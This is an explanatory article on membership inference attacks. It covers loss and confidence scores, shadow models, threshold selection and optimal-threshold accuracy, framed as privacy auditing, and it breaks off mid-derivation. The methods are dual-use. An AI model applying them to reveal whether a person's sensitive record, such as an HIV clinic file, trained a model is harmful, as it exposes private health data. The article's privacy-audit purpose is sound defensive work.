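# Threshold-based membership inference attacks and their use as a privacy audit

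## What a membership test asks of a model

A membership inference attack is a procedure for working out whether a particular record was in a machine learning model's training set. The attacker has the record and can send inputs to the model, but has no list of its training data. Developers and auditors run the same procedure on models whose training data they know, to measure how much information about individual records leaks through the model's output.

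Suppose a clinic that treats only people with HIV trains a model on its patients' files. The model uses age, weight, blood counts and past illnesses to predict whether a patient will have zero, one, or several hospital admissions in the coming year. An insurer gains access to the model and has an applicant's general medical file, which lists hospital admissions but doesn't mention HIV. If the insurer can establish that the applicant's record was in the training set, it learns that the applicant has HIV, because everyone in the training set does.

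*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) describes two ways in which membership can disclose something private. The whole dataset may come from a sensitive setting, such as a clinic, an addiction treatment programme or a mental health study. Or the records may contain a confidential field, such as a diagnosis, and confirming that someone's record is in the data may reveal what that field holds. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) describes a variant in medical research, where studies often compare patients with a healthy control group, so learning which group a person belonged to reveals whether that person is ill. By contrast, learning that a particular photograph of a lorry was in a training set would usually do little harm. The harm depends on the dataset, but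 the test measures only how well an attacker can detect membership.

### Confidence and loss

The clinic's model is a classifier: for each input it outputs a probability for every possible label. A neural network first computes a raw number $z_k$ for each label $k$, and a final step called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

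For one patient, the model might output probabilities of 0.90 for no admission, 0.07 for one and 0.03 for several. Confidence here means the probability of the correct label, so if the patient had no admission, the model's confidence on this record is 0.90. The loss is the penalty that training is meant to reduce. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence, so this record has a loss of $-\ln 0.90$, or about 0.11. If the patient had been admitted once, the confidence would be 0.07 and the loss about 2.66. Anyone who can see the probabilities and knows the correct label can calculate the confidence and the loss.

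During training, the algorithm processes the records in small batches. For each batch, it calculates how the loss would change with every weight in the network, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Lower loss on a record means higher confidence on it, so repeated passes over the training set directly raise confidence on members. Confidence on a new patient rises only as far as that patient resembles those in the training set. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, note that a large enough network easily reaches 100% accuracy on its training data, and that the hard part is doing well on other data.

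The generalization gap is how much better a model does on its training data than on fresh data from the same source, measured in accuracy or average loss. A model with a large gap is overfitted. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) used Google's commercial prediction service to train a model on 10,000 shoppers' purchase histories. The model assigned 99.9% of those shoppers to the right one of 100 shopping styles, but only about 66% of other shoppers. Medical models are also prone to overfitting because hospitals often have few patients to train on. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), small cohorts often produce models that memorize heavily.

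High confidence alone does not prove membership. A model may assign a confidence of 0.99 to a typical patient file it was not trained on, and 0.60 to an unusual file it was trained on. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) requires a credible audit to separate the effect of membership from differences between the records.

### The membership experiment

Yeom and colleagues turned the question into an experiment with a definite score. It runs as follows.

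1. Draw $n$ records at random from a population of records. These are the training set. Train the model on them.
2. Toss a fair coin.
3. On heads, pick a record at random from the training set. On tails, draw a fresh record from the population.
4. Show the attacker the record and the model, and ask which way the coin fell. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0.

An attacker who ignores the model will be right half the time. To see what a better attacker achieves, it helps to count the two coin outcomes separately. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack calls members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. Say that an attack faces 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and gives the answer "member" for 700 of the members and 400 of the non-members. Its TPR is 0.70 and its FPR is 0.40. Because the coin is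 fair, the chance of a correct answer is the average of the TPR and of the share of non-members that the attack gets right:

$$\Pr[\text{correct}] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TPR} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-\text{FPR}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.70 + 0.60) = 0.65$$

Yeom and colleagues rescale this so that guessing scores zero and a perfect attack scores one. They call the result the membership advantage:

$$\text{Adv} = 2\Pr[\text{correct}] - 1 = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 0.30$$

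The experiment assumes that the attacker has the complete record with its correct label, access to the model, the size of the training set and knowledge of the population the records came from. The attacker does not have the training set itself. The definition permits access to the model's internal weights, although the attacks that Yeom and colleagues build on it need only the model's outputs. In the clinic example, the insurer must already hold the applicant's file in the form the model expects and know how often the applicant went to hospital. An insurer might well have all that, but a stranger probably would not.

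The fresh record in step 3 comes from the whole population, including the training set, so in rare cases a "non-member" is really a member. Yeom and colleagues accept this small flaw on purpose. Some records may be so common that almost any training set would contain them. If non-members came only from outside the training set, these records would almost never appear as non-members, and an attacker could answer "member" without consulting the model. Drawing from the whole population removes this advantage, so whatever the attacker gains must come from the model. Carlini and colleagues instead draw fresh records only from outside the training set. For a large population with few repeated records, the two versions give practically the same answer.

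Auditors rarely run this experiment because each run requires a new training set and a new model. Instead, they calculate the two rates for one finished model, using a sample of its members and an equally large sample of records that the developer kept out of training. The result describes only that model, whereas Yeom and colleagues' advantage is an average over all the training sets that could be drawn from the population.

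### From pooled DNA to shadow models

Geneticists encountered membership inference before machine learning researchers did. Studies of the genetics of disease used to publish how common a given variant was among their participants at each of several hundred thousand positions in the genome. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that these figures could expose individual participants, although geneticists had assumed that averaging over many people hid them.

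Their test compares three numbers at each position $j$: the frequency of the variant in the person of interest, $Y_j$, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 because people carry two copies of most of the genome; its frequency in the pool, $M_j$; and its frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry, $\text{Pop}_j$. The score for the position is

$$D_j = |Y_j - \text{Pop}_j| - |Y_j - M_j|$$

which is positive when the person is closer to the pool than to the reference population. Take a variant with a frequency of 0.40 in the population, and a person who carries it on both copies. In a pool of 60 people this person's contribution would shift the expected frequency from 0.40 to 0.41, and $D_j$ would be 0.60 − 0.59 = 0.01. Random variation among the other 59 people swamps a shift that small. But the person pulls the pool in their own direction at every position, while the random variation goes both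 ways and tends to cancel out. Homer and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over all positions and tested whether the average was reliably above zero.

In simulations, 10,000 to 50,000 positions were enough to detect people whose DNA made up between 10% and 0.1% of the mixture. In the laboratory, the team mixed real samples and identified everyone in the pools of more than 40 people, with no false positives. Two-person mixtures produced false positives, all close relatives of someone in the mixture. Either parent's genome was enough to detect a child.

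The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) removed the pooled statistics of individual studies from its public databases on 25 August, four days before the paper appeared, and required researchers to apply for access (NIH, 2008). It knew of no case in which anyone had used the method against its data, and it noted that an attacker would first need a detailed genetic profile of the target from another source. Ten years later, NIH reopened most of these results to the public but kept extra protection available for sensitive studies, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatizing traits. Green (2018), in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, reported that NIH still knew of no matches outside research meant to show that matching was possible. It is impossible to tell from this record whether the restrictions prevented any misuse.

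Shokri and colleagues carried the question over to machine learning, where the attacker can query a model but has no published averages to compare with. They trained a second classifier, the attack classifier, to recognise the target model's outputs on members. This classifier has to learn from outputs on known members and known non-members, and the attacker has none for the target model. So they trained shadow models, which imitate the target and whose training sets the attacker chooses and therefore knows.

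The attacker first collects data resembling the target's training data and trains several shadow models on different samples of it, using the same algorithm or commercial service as the target. The attacker then queries each shadow model with its own training records and an equal number of records from outside its training set, and labels the outputs "in" or "out". The attacker uses these labelled outputs to train a separate attack classifier for each class the target predicts, because outputs differ between classes. Finally, the attacker queries the target with the record in question and passes the output to the attack classifier for the relevant class. The attack assumes that similar models trained in similar ways behave similarly on their training records.

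The results varied greatly with the target model. Against the Google-trained shopping model, the attack's precision was 93.5%, meaning that 93.5% of the records it labeled as members were members, and it found 99% of all members. Half of the test set were members, so guessing would give a precision of 50%. Against a model that the same service trained to predict income from census data, precision was 50.3%, no better than chance. That model's accuracy was 84.8% on the training data and 84.2% on fresh data, so it had almost no generalization gap. It also had only two labels, so its output gave the attack little information.

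The experiment closest to the clinic example used hospital records from Texas. The target model predicted which of 100 common procedures a patient had undergone, and it was right for 66% of the patients in its training set and 51% of others. Shokri and colleagues reported that the attack was over 70% accurate. The attack's precision was above 85% for more than 20 of the 100 procedures, so a single figure for the whole model doesn't show the large differences between groups of patients.

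An attacker can train the shadow models without real data. In one version, Shokri and colleagues generated artificial shopper records by altering random records until the target model classified them confidently. Precision stayed at about 90%, which they present as the accuracy of the attack, but the attack found only 53% of the members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, these figures imply that it classified roughly 73% of records correctly, which is well above chance but much less alarming than 90%.

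Shadow models take a lot of compute to train, and these experiments used between 8 and 100 of them for each attack. Yeom and colleagues later got nearly the same performance by comparing the target model's loss on a record with a threshold, which requires no extra models.

### Why auditors adopted the test

Shokri and colleagues proposed their attack as a way to measure leakage and compare defences. This use caught on largely because it is convenient. Other ways of measuring how much a model memorizes involve changing the training run, for instance by planting unusual records in the data and checking for them afterwards. Carlini and colleagues say most auditors run a membership inference attack instead because of this up-front work. An auditor needs the outputs of a finished model and two sets of labelled records, one from inside the training set and one from outside it. The result is a single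 number with a natural zero point, which a manager can compare across models without knowing how they were built.

The test is also closely related to differential privacy, the leading formal definition of privacy. Differential privacy is a proven limit on how much one record can change the distribution of a training algorithm's output. For any two training sets that differ in one record, the probability that the resulting model falls in any given set of models is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as high for one as for the other, plus $\delta$. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training. The closer $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are to zero, the harder it is to tell from the finished model whether a given record was in the data. Membership inference is an attempt to tell exactly that, and Yeom and colleagues proved that $\varepsilon$ caps the advantage any attacker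 can have in their experiment.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, issued an opinion on when a developer may claim that an AI model is anonymous and therefore outside data protection law. EDPB (2024) names membership inference among the attacks that developers could test for, and cautions that good results against well-known attacks are evidence of resistance to those attacks only. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it must be insignificant for every person whose data went into training. An attack's average accuracy can't show this, because an attack that does no better than chance across 10,000 records could still be right about a few of them every time.

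## Choosing the score and placing the threshold

A threshold attack computes a single score from the model's output on a record and compares that score with a threshold. The attacker has to choose which score to use and where to set the threshold. An auditor makes the same choices, and two auditors who choose differently can get quite different results from the same model.

### Four scores

The most direct score is the confidence. Write $p_y$ for the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$. The attacker picks a threshold $\zeta$ and calls the record a member if $p_y \ge \zeta$. An attacker who prefers to work with the loss calls it a member if

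$$-\ln p_y \le -\ln \zeta$$

These two rules always agree, because $-\ln p$ falls whenever $p$ rises. If $\zeta = 0.80$, the loss threshold is 0.22. A confidence of 0.90 (a loss of 0.11) passes both tests, and a confidence of 0.07 (a loss of 2.66) fails both. So a "confidence attack" in one paper and a "loss attack" in another are the same attack, unless their thresholds don't correspond or the software rounded the numbers.

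Prediction entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over the labels:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy of the model's output is zero when one label gets all the probability, and highest when every label gets the same share. Training pushes the output on a member towards a probability of 1 for the correct label, so outputs on members tend to have low entropy. The attacker calls a record a member if the entropy of the model's output on it is below a threshold.

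This formula doesn't use the correct label, so an attacker can compute the score without knowing it, but the omission also makes the score unreliable. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, point out that entropy is zero whenever a model gives one label a probability of 1, whether that label is right or wrong. A confident error is good evidence that the record was not in the training set, since training would have lowered the loss on it, but an attacker who relies on entropy takes the error as evidence that the record was in the set.

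Song and Mittal's remedy is a modified entropy that treats the correct label differently from the others:

$$M = -(1-p_y)\ln p_y \;-\; \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \ln(1-p_i)$$

The first term shrinks as the probability of the correct label rises, and each term in the sum grows as the probability of a wrong label rises. A confident correct answer scores close to zero, and the score for an error grows without limit as the model's confidence in it approaches 1. The clinic's output of 0.90 for no admission, 0.07 for one and 0.03 for several has an entropy of 0.39 whichever outcome the patient had. If the patient had no admission, the modified entropy is 0.02 and the loss is 0.11. If the patient had several, the modified entropy is 5.48 and the loss is 3.51.

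With two labels, the formula reduces to $-2(1-p_y)\ln p_y$, which depends only on the confidence and falls as the confidence rises. Any threshold on modified entropy is then equivalent to a threshold on confidence. With three or more labels, modified entropy also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong labels.

Song and Mittal compared these scores on neural networks trained without any privacy defence. Half of the test records were members, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The table gives the attack accuracy for each score and for a baseline that classifies a record as a member whenever the model predicts its label correctly.

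| Dataset | Model's accuracy on fresh data | Correct prediction | Confidence | Entropy | Modified entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 83.0% | 58.5% | 73.7% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| Purchase100 (shopping) | 80.9% | 59.5% | 67.1% | 65.7% | 67.1% |
| Location30 (places visited) | 60.7% | 68.7% | 76.3% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Texas100 (hospital stays) | 52.3% | 64.4% | 67.8% | 60.2% | 67.7% |

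Plain entropy did nearly as well as the other scores on datasets where the model made few mistakes on fresh data. On the two datasets where the model made many, entropy did worse than checking whether the prediction was right. Modified entropy did better than plain entropy on every dataset, but only about as well as confidence on three of the four. For most audits the loss or the confidence is enough, and modified entropy can serve as a second check without further queries to the model.

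### A threshold at the average training loss

Yeom and colleagues set the threshold at the model's average training loss. Developers often publish this figure along with the model's design, so the attacker may need no other information about the training set. The attacker queries the model once with the record, computes the loss from the output, and answers "member" if the loss is no higher than the average.

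They tested it on image classifiers for the standard collections MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). They split each collection evenly into a training set and a test set, then compared the results with those of Shokri and colleagues' attack, which needs many shadow models, on networks of the same size. Both attacks found more than 99% of the members.

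| Image collection | Precision, average-loss threshold | Precision, shadow models |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.505 | 0.517 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.694 | 0.72–0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | above 0.99 |

On MNIST, the attack found 99% of members by labeling nearly every record a member. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its precision of 0.505 implies a false positive rate of about 97% and an accuracy of about 51%. The same calculation gives a false positive rate of about 44% and an accuracy of 78% on CIFAR-10, and about 14% and 93% on CIFAR-100.

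Yeom and colleagues describe their attack as only slightly less precise than the shadow-model attack, which is fair for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the average-loss threshold wrongly labeled about one non-member in seven as a member, while the shadow-model attack mislabeled fewer than one in a hundred. Because the threshold attack takes little compute, it is still a very good choice for an auditor who wants a quick overall figure, but it would be a poor choice for someone who has to be right about each record it flags.

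### Where two error distributions cross

The average training loss is a convenient threshold, but not necessarily the best one. The best threshold depends on how the scores of members and non-members are distributed. Suppose an attacker starts with a very strict threshold and gradually relaxes it. Each step admits more members, which raises the TPR, and more non-members, which raises the FPR. A step is worth taking as long as it admits a larger share of the members than of the non-members. The attacker should therefore stop where the two distributions cross, at the score that is equally common in both groups.

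Yeom and colleagues worked this out exactly for models that predict a quantity. Suppose that the clinic's model predicted how many days a patient will spend in hospital, and let $\epsilon$ be the true number minus the prediction. Assume that the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation $\sigma_S$ on the training set and a larger one, $\sigma_D$, on fresh data. At the crossing point the two densities are equal:

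$$\frac{1}{\sigma_S}e^{-\epsilon^2/2\sigma_S^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_D}e^{-\epsilon^2/2\sigma_D^2}$$

Write $r$ for the ratio $\sigma_D/\sigma_S$. Taking logarithms and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the threshold:

$$\epsilon_{\text{eq}} = \sigma_D\sqrt{\frac{2\ln r}{r^2-1}}$$

The attacker calls a patient a member if the error is smaller than the threshold in either direction. Suppose the typical error is one day for patients in the training set and two days for everyone else, so $r = 2$. The threshold is 1.36 days, and about 83% of members and 50% of non-members have errors below it. The membership advantage is the difference, about 0.32, which corresponds to an accuracy of 66%. The attacker is therefore wrong about one record in three, even though most developers would regard errors twice as large on fresh data as severe overfitting.

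The advantage is zero when the two spreads are equal and approaches 1 as the ratio grows. The calculation requires both standard deviations, but developers often publish only one. Yeom and colleagues suggest that the attacker then assume the model overfits very little and set the threshold at $\sigma_S$, the limit of the crossing point as $r$ approaches 1. In the hospital example, this threshold would be one day, giving a TPR of 68%, an FPR of 38% and an advantage of 0.30, so the attacker loses very little by not knowing $\sigma_D$. The loss is larger when the model overfits heavily, because 32% of members always have an error above $\sigma_S$, so the advantage can never exceed 0.68.

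The formulas were tested on linear regression and decision tree models, using data on gene activity in rats, warfarin doses for 4,819 patients and Netflix film ratings. When the attacker knew both spreads, the measured advantage agreed with the theory. With only the training spread, the attacker did much better than the formula predicted, and sometimes better than with the theoretically ideal crossing point. This happened because far more errors on the training data were close to zero than a normal distribution predicts, so a stricter threshold worked better. The crossing point is the best threshold only if the attacker has the right distributions.

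### Learning thresholds from a shadow model

An attacker who doesn't know the two distributions can estimate them from a shadow model. One is often enough for this purpose, because the attacker is looking for a single number and not training a second classifier. Song and Mittal go a step further and learn one threshold for each class:

1. Train a shadow model on data resembling the target's.
2. Compute its confidence on its own training records and on records it has not seen.
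3. For each label $y$, find the threshold $\tau_y$ that best separates the two groups among records with that label.
4. Call a record with label $y$ a member of the target's training set if the target's confidence on it is at least $\tau_y$.

Step 3 uses a separate threshold for each class because a model may be more confident about some classes than others, for example because they are common in the training data. A hospital model might give a confidence of 0.95 for a new patient with a routine procedure and only 0.60 for a patient from its training data with a rare one. A single threshold would misclassify at least one of them. On the undefended Texas hospital model, separate thresholds raised the accuracy of the confidence attack from 64.7% to 67.8%. On a version that Song and Mittal had stopped training early to limit overfitting, they raised it from 55.8% to 59.4%.

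Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, also tried a separate threshold for each class, with mixed results. On shopping data, class thresholds raised the best membership advantage of Shokri and colleagues' attack from about 0.51 to 0.60 but did not raise that of the loss attack. The loss attack's highest achievable precision rose from 76% to 92% on the Texas hospital records and from 58% to 93% on news articles, but only from 73.0% to 73.4% on the shopping data. Class thresholds also need many records. The Texas training set has 10,000 records in 100 classes, or about 100 members per class on average, which gives only a rough estimate of each threshold. The rarest procedures have even fewer records, and these may be the ones that patients would least like to have exposed.

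### A threshold for a chosen false positive rate

The thresholds so far aim at accuracy, or at something close to it. An attacker may have another aim. An insurer that means to turn applicants down would perhaps accept missing most members in order to avoid false accusations. Jayaraman and colleagues devised a procedure for an attacker who begins with the highest false positive rate, $\alpha$, that they are willing to tolerate:

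1. Draw a fresh training set from the same population, of the same size as the target's, and train a model on it in the same way.
2. Compute the attack's score for members and non-members of this model, mixed in the proportion that the attacker expects to meet.
3. Among the thresholds that keep the false positive rate at or below $\alpha$, take the one with the highest true positive rate.
4. Use that threshold on the target.

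The attacker can also repeat this for many values of $\alpha$ to look for the threshold that maximises precision or membership advantage. Jayaraman and colleagues did so for a network trained to sort 10,000 shoppers into 100 styles. It correctly classified every shopper in its training set and 71% of others. The table compares the resulting thresholds with the average training loss. In every row, the score is the loss. Jayaraman and colleagues report precision and advantage, and the other rates follow from these.

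| Aim of the threshold | Loss threshold | TPR | FPR | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training loss | 0.00010 | 64% | 30% | 68% | 67% |
| Highest precision | 0.00037 | 96% | 35% | 73% | 80% |
| Highest advantage | 0.00060 | 99% | 37% | 73% | 81% |

Moving the threshold from 0.0001 to 0.0006 raised the accuracy by 14 points. A threshold set at the average training loss had identified over 99% of members in Yeom and colleagues' image experiments, but here it missed more than a third. An auditor who used it would have reported an advantage of 0.34, a little over half of the 0.62 that a loss threshold could achieve on this model. On the news articles, however, the tuned threshold did no better than the average training loss, presumably because a threshold that suits one model does not transfer perfectly to another.

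In the same shopping model, about 959 of 10,000 non-members had a loss of exactly zero. Any single loss threshold that accepts any records also accepts these, so the false positive rate cannot go below about 10%, and an attacker who wants 1% has no usable threshold. In theory softmax never produces a probability of exactly 1, so the zeros probably come from rounding. An auditor should check for such ties before reporting a result at a low false positive rate.

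Very low losses turned out to be poor evidence of membership. Jayaraman and colleagues found that some members were concentrated in a narrow band of small but non-zero losses. They built an attack that sets both a lower and an upper limit on the loss, and also tests whether small random changes to a record tend to increase its loss. Its precision was 98%, compared with 73% for the best single loss threshold. However, it identified only about one member in a thousand, which would barely change an average accuracy.

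An attacker with many records known not to be in the training set can control false positives more simply. In *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021) compute the target's loss on these records and set the threshold at the $\alpha$-percentile of those losses, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated false positive rate. With 1,000 non-members and a tolerated rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest loss. This method needs no shadow model because the threshold is fitted to the target itself.

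Ye and colleagues compared this simple method with an attack that learned a threshold for each class from 1,000 shadow models. They measured each attack by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member; chance is 0.5. On three shopping models, the simple method scored 0.82, 0.76 and 0.69, and the shadow-model attack did no better despite the extra computation, scoring 0.81, 0.75 and 0.69. But on another model, which they had trained with a cap on the size of each update, the simple method scored only 0.55, while the shadow-model attack scored 0.65.

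### The best threshold in hindsight

Auditors know which records are members, so they can try every threshold on the records they are testing and keep the one with the highest accuracy. That accuracy is called the optimal-threshold accuracy. A real attacker can't choose a threshold this way, so the figure is an upper bound on the accuracy any attacker could achieve on those records with that score and a single threshold.

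Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, found that choosing the threshold on the test records gave nearly the same accuracy as choosing it on separate records. In most of machine learning, choosing it on the test data would be cheating, but they explain that a single number can't overfit much. This argument doesn't apply to a hundred class thresholds, each fitted to a few dozen records, so an auditor should choose those on one set of records and measure accuracy on another.

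### Why the loss might be enough

All of these attacks use only the model's output. An auditor usually has the model's weights as well, but Sablayrolles and colleagues argued that, under certain assumptions, the weights reveal nothing more about membership than the loss does.

Suppose that each record enters the training set with probability $\lambda$, and that the attacker knows everything about the other records and wants to know only whether record $z_1$ went in. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models. The key assumption is that training produces a model with weights $\theta$ with a probability proportional to

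$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{training set}} \ell(\theta, z_i)\right)$$

where $\ell(\theta, z_i)$ is the model's loss on record $z_i$. Models with a low total training loss are more likely, and the "temperature" $T$ sets how random the outcome is. Near $T = 0$, training always finds the model that fits best.

If $z_1$ joins the training set, the sum gains one term. The probability of each possible model is then multiplied by $e^{-\ell(\theta, z_1)/T}$ and rescaled so that the total is still one. The rescaling factor is the average of the same expression over all the models $t$ that training without $z_1$ might produce. So the observed model is more likely with $z_1$ in the training set than without it by a factor of

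$$\frac{\Pr[\theta \mid z_1 \text{ in}]}{\Pr[\theta \mid z_1 \text{ out}]} = \frac{e^{-\ell(\theta,z_1)/T}}{\operatorname{avg}_t\, e^{-\ell(t,z_1)/T}}$$

The logarithm of this factor is

$$\frac{\tau(z_1) - \ell(\theta, z_1)}{T}, \qquad \tau(z_1) = -T\ln\left(\operatorname{avg}_t\, e^{-\ell(t,z_1)/T}\right)$$

This expression depends on the target's weights only through the loss on $z_1$, so an attacker who can calculate $\tau(z_1)$ and see the loss gains nothing by inspecting the weights. If the loss equals $\tau(z_1)$, the probability of membership is still $\lambda$. The further the loss is below $\tau(z_1)$, the more likely the record was in the training set. An attacker who does not know the other records has to average over their possible values.

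The result supports using the loss as a score but undermines using one threshold for every record. The quantity $\tau(z_1)$ is roughly the loss that models typically have on this record when they haven't trained on it, and that varies from record to record. In the earlier example, the typical patient file gets a confidence of 0.99 without having been in the training set, so its loss is 0.01. The unusual file was in the training set but gets only 0.60, so its loss is 0.51. Any single threshold that correctly classifies the unusual file as a member also misclassifies the typical one. But if models that never saw the unusual file would give it a confidence of only 0.20, its own threshold is around 1.6, well above its loss of 0.51. The typical file gets 0.99 from nearly every model, so its loss of 0.01 is not evidence either way about membership.

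Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, found this problem in language models trained on the medical notes of 46,520 patients. Moving the single threshold did not improve precision, which was 61.5% with the threshold at the average training loss and 61.2% with it set for 10% false positives. At the second threshold, the attack found 15.6% of the members, whereas an attack that compared each note's score with its score under a reference model found 79.2%.

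Sablayrolles and colleagues saw much less benefit from setting a separate threshold for each image. On CIFAR-10, a single loss threshold was 77.1% accurate, and separate thresholds estimated from 30 shadow models were 77.6% accurate. The estimated thresholds were all close to a central value, so they changed few decisions. Sablayrolles and colleagues suspect that the images varied too much for good estimates. The single threshold was more accurate than Shokri and colleagues' attack, which achieved 73.9%. Sablayrolles and colleagues think this is partly because the older attack classifier received probabilities and had to learn the logarithm. Confidences of 0.9999 and 0.999999 are nearly equal as probabilities, but the loss for the first is about a hundred times the loss for the second.

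Researchers disagree about how far the theorem applies to ordinary neural networks. In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) object to the assumed distribution of models, which describes training in which the steps shrink towards zero and the algorithm adds carefully chosen noise. Developers normally use stochastic gradient descent, with a limited number of steps that stay fairly large. For that method, Suri and colleagues derive a different ideal score, which combines the loss with how strongly the record pulls on the weights and whether it pulls in the same direction as the rest of the training data. Computing the added terms requires the weights. The derivation also makes assumptions, including that removing one record barely changes the shape of the loss around the final model.

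On a small shopping model, Suri and colleagues' attack had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.53 for the loss threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, their attack found 13.7% of members, while the loss threshold found 1.0%, the same as guessing. Some of that lead comes from their attack's use of every other record in the training set, without which it does much worse. To test this, they gave a loss-based attack the same knowledge, on a version of the model with less training data. The loss-based attack reached an AUC of 0.74 and theirs reached 0.79, so access to the weights still seemed to help.

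Earlier evidence for using the weights was weaker. An attack that used the loss's sensitivity to each weight beat Song and Mittal's best output-only attack, when they reran the comparison, by 6 points on shopping data but by less than 1 point on hospital records and photographs. The loss remains a sensible choice for a real attacker, who rarely has the weights and almost never has the rest of the training set. An auditor has both. An auditor who tested only the loss on Suri and colleagues' shopping model would have found almost no leakage.

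## Calculating the optimal-threshold accuracy

Once an auditor has chosen a score and collected the model's outputs on members and non-members, they can find the best threshold with a few lines of code. Interpreting the result takes more care, because the search also picks up chance differences between the two groups.

### The formula and the algorithm

He, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, used the measure to test whether image classifiers leak more when developers train them to withstand deliberately altered images. For $n$ members, $m$ non-members and a threshold $\zeta$ on the confidence $p_y$, they define the accuracy as

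$$\text{Acc}(\zeta) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\#\{\text{members with } p_y \ge \zeta\}}{n} + \frac{\#\{\text{non-members with } p_y < \zeta\}}{m}\right)$$

The optimal-threshold accuracy is the highest value of $\text{Acc}(\zeta)$ over all $\zeta$. He and colleagues find it by trying every possible threshold. This is feasible because $\text{Acc}(\zeta)$ changes only when $\zeta$ passes the confidence of one of the records, so the auditor needs to try only the confidences that occur in the data, plus one threshold above them all. Sorting the records first makes a single pass enough:

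1. Compute the model's confidence on every record and note whether the record is a member.
2. Sort all the records together, from the highest confidence to the lowest.
3. Set both counts, of members and of non-members admitted so far, to zero, and set the best accuracy so far to 50%.
4. Move down the list. At each new confidence value, add every record with that value to the counts, then compute the accuracy from them.
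5. Whenever the accuracy beats the best so far, store it along with the current confidence value, which is the threshold.

For the loss, sort from lowest to highest instead.

Records with the same score must enter together in step 4. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) examined an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with zero loss on around 23% of both its training images and its test images. A program that admitted tied records one at a time, members first, would count 23% of the members before any non-member, and would report an accuracy of at least 61.5% because of the ties alone.

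The formula divides each count by the size of its own group, so each group has half the weight in the result regardless of its size. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. If the auditor counted correct answers across all the images, an attack that always answered "member" would be right 83% of the time. Under the formula it scores 50%, which is appropriate because the attack ignores the model. Equal weighting also matches the fair coin in Yeom and colleagues' experiment. However, it gives each record in the smaller group more weight, so one CIFAR-10 test image affects the result as much as five training images.

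### Ten records worked through

Suppose an auditor tests five members, with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and five non-members, with confidences of 0.98, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30. The table shows each step of the algorithm as it moves down the sorted list. The lead is the number of members minus the number of non-members admitted so far.

| Threshold | Record admitted | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Lead |
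|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.99 | none | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.99 | member | 20% | 0% | 60% | 1 |
| 0.98 | non-member | 20% | 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.97 | member | 40% | 20% | 60% | 1 |
| 0.95 | member | 60% | 20% | 70% | 2 |
| 0.90 | member | 80% | 20% | 80% | 3 |
| 0.85 | non-member | 80% | 40% | 70% | 2 |
| 0.70 | non-member | 80% | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| 0.60 | member | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2 |
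| 0.55 | non-member | 100% | 80% | 60% | 1 |
| 0.30 | non-member | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 |

The best threshold is 0.90, with an accuracy of 80% and a membership advantage of 0.6. It correctly identifies four of the five members and misclassifies one non-member, which has a confidence of 0.98. Any threshold above 0.85 and up to 0.90 does equally well on these ten records, but the choice would affect the classification of a new record with a confidence of 0.87.

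If the attacker must avoid all false positives, the threshold has to be above 0.98. Only the member at 0.99 passes, so the attack identifies one of the five members, a true positive rate of 20%. On the same ten records, the attack's accuracy at the optimal threshold is 80%.

### The largest gap between two curves

The share of non-members below the threshold is $1 - \text{FPR}$, so the formula becomes

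$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TPR} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{FPR}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

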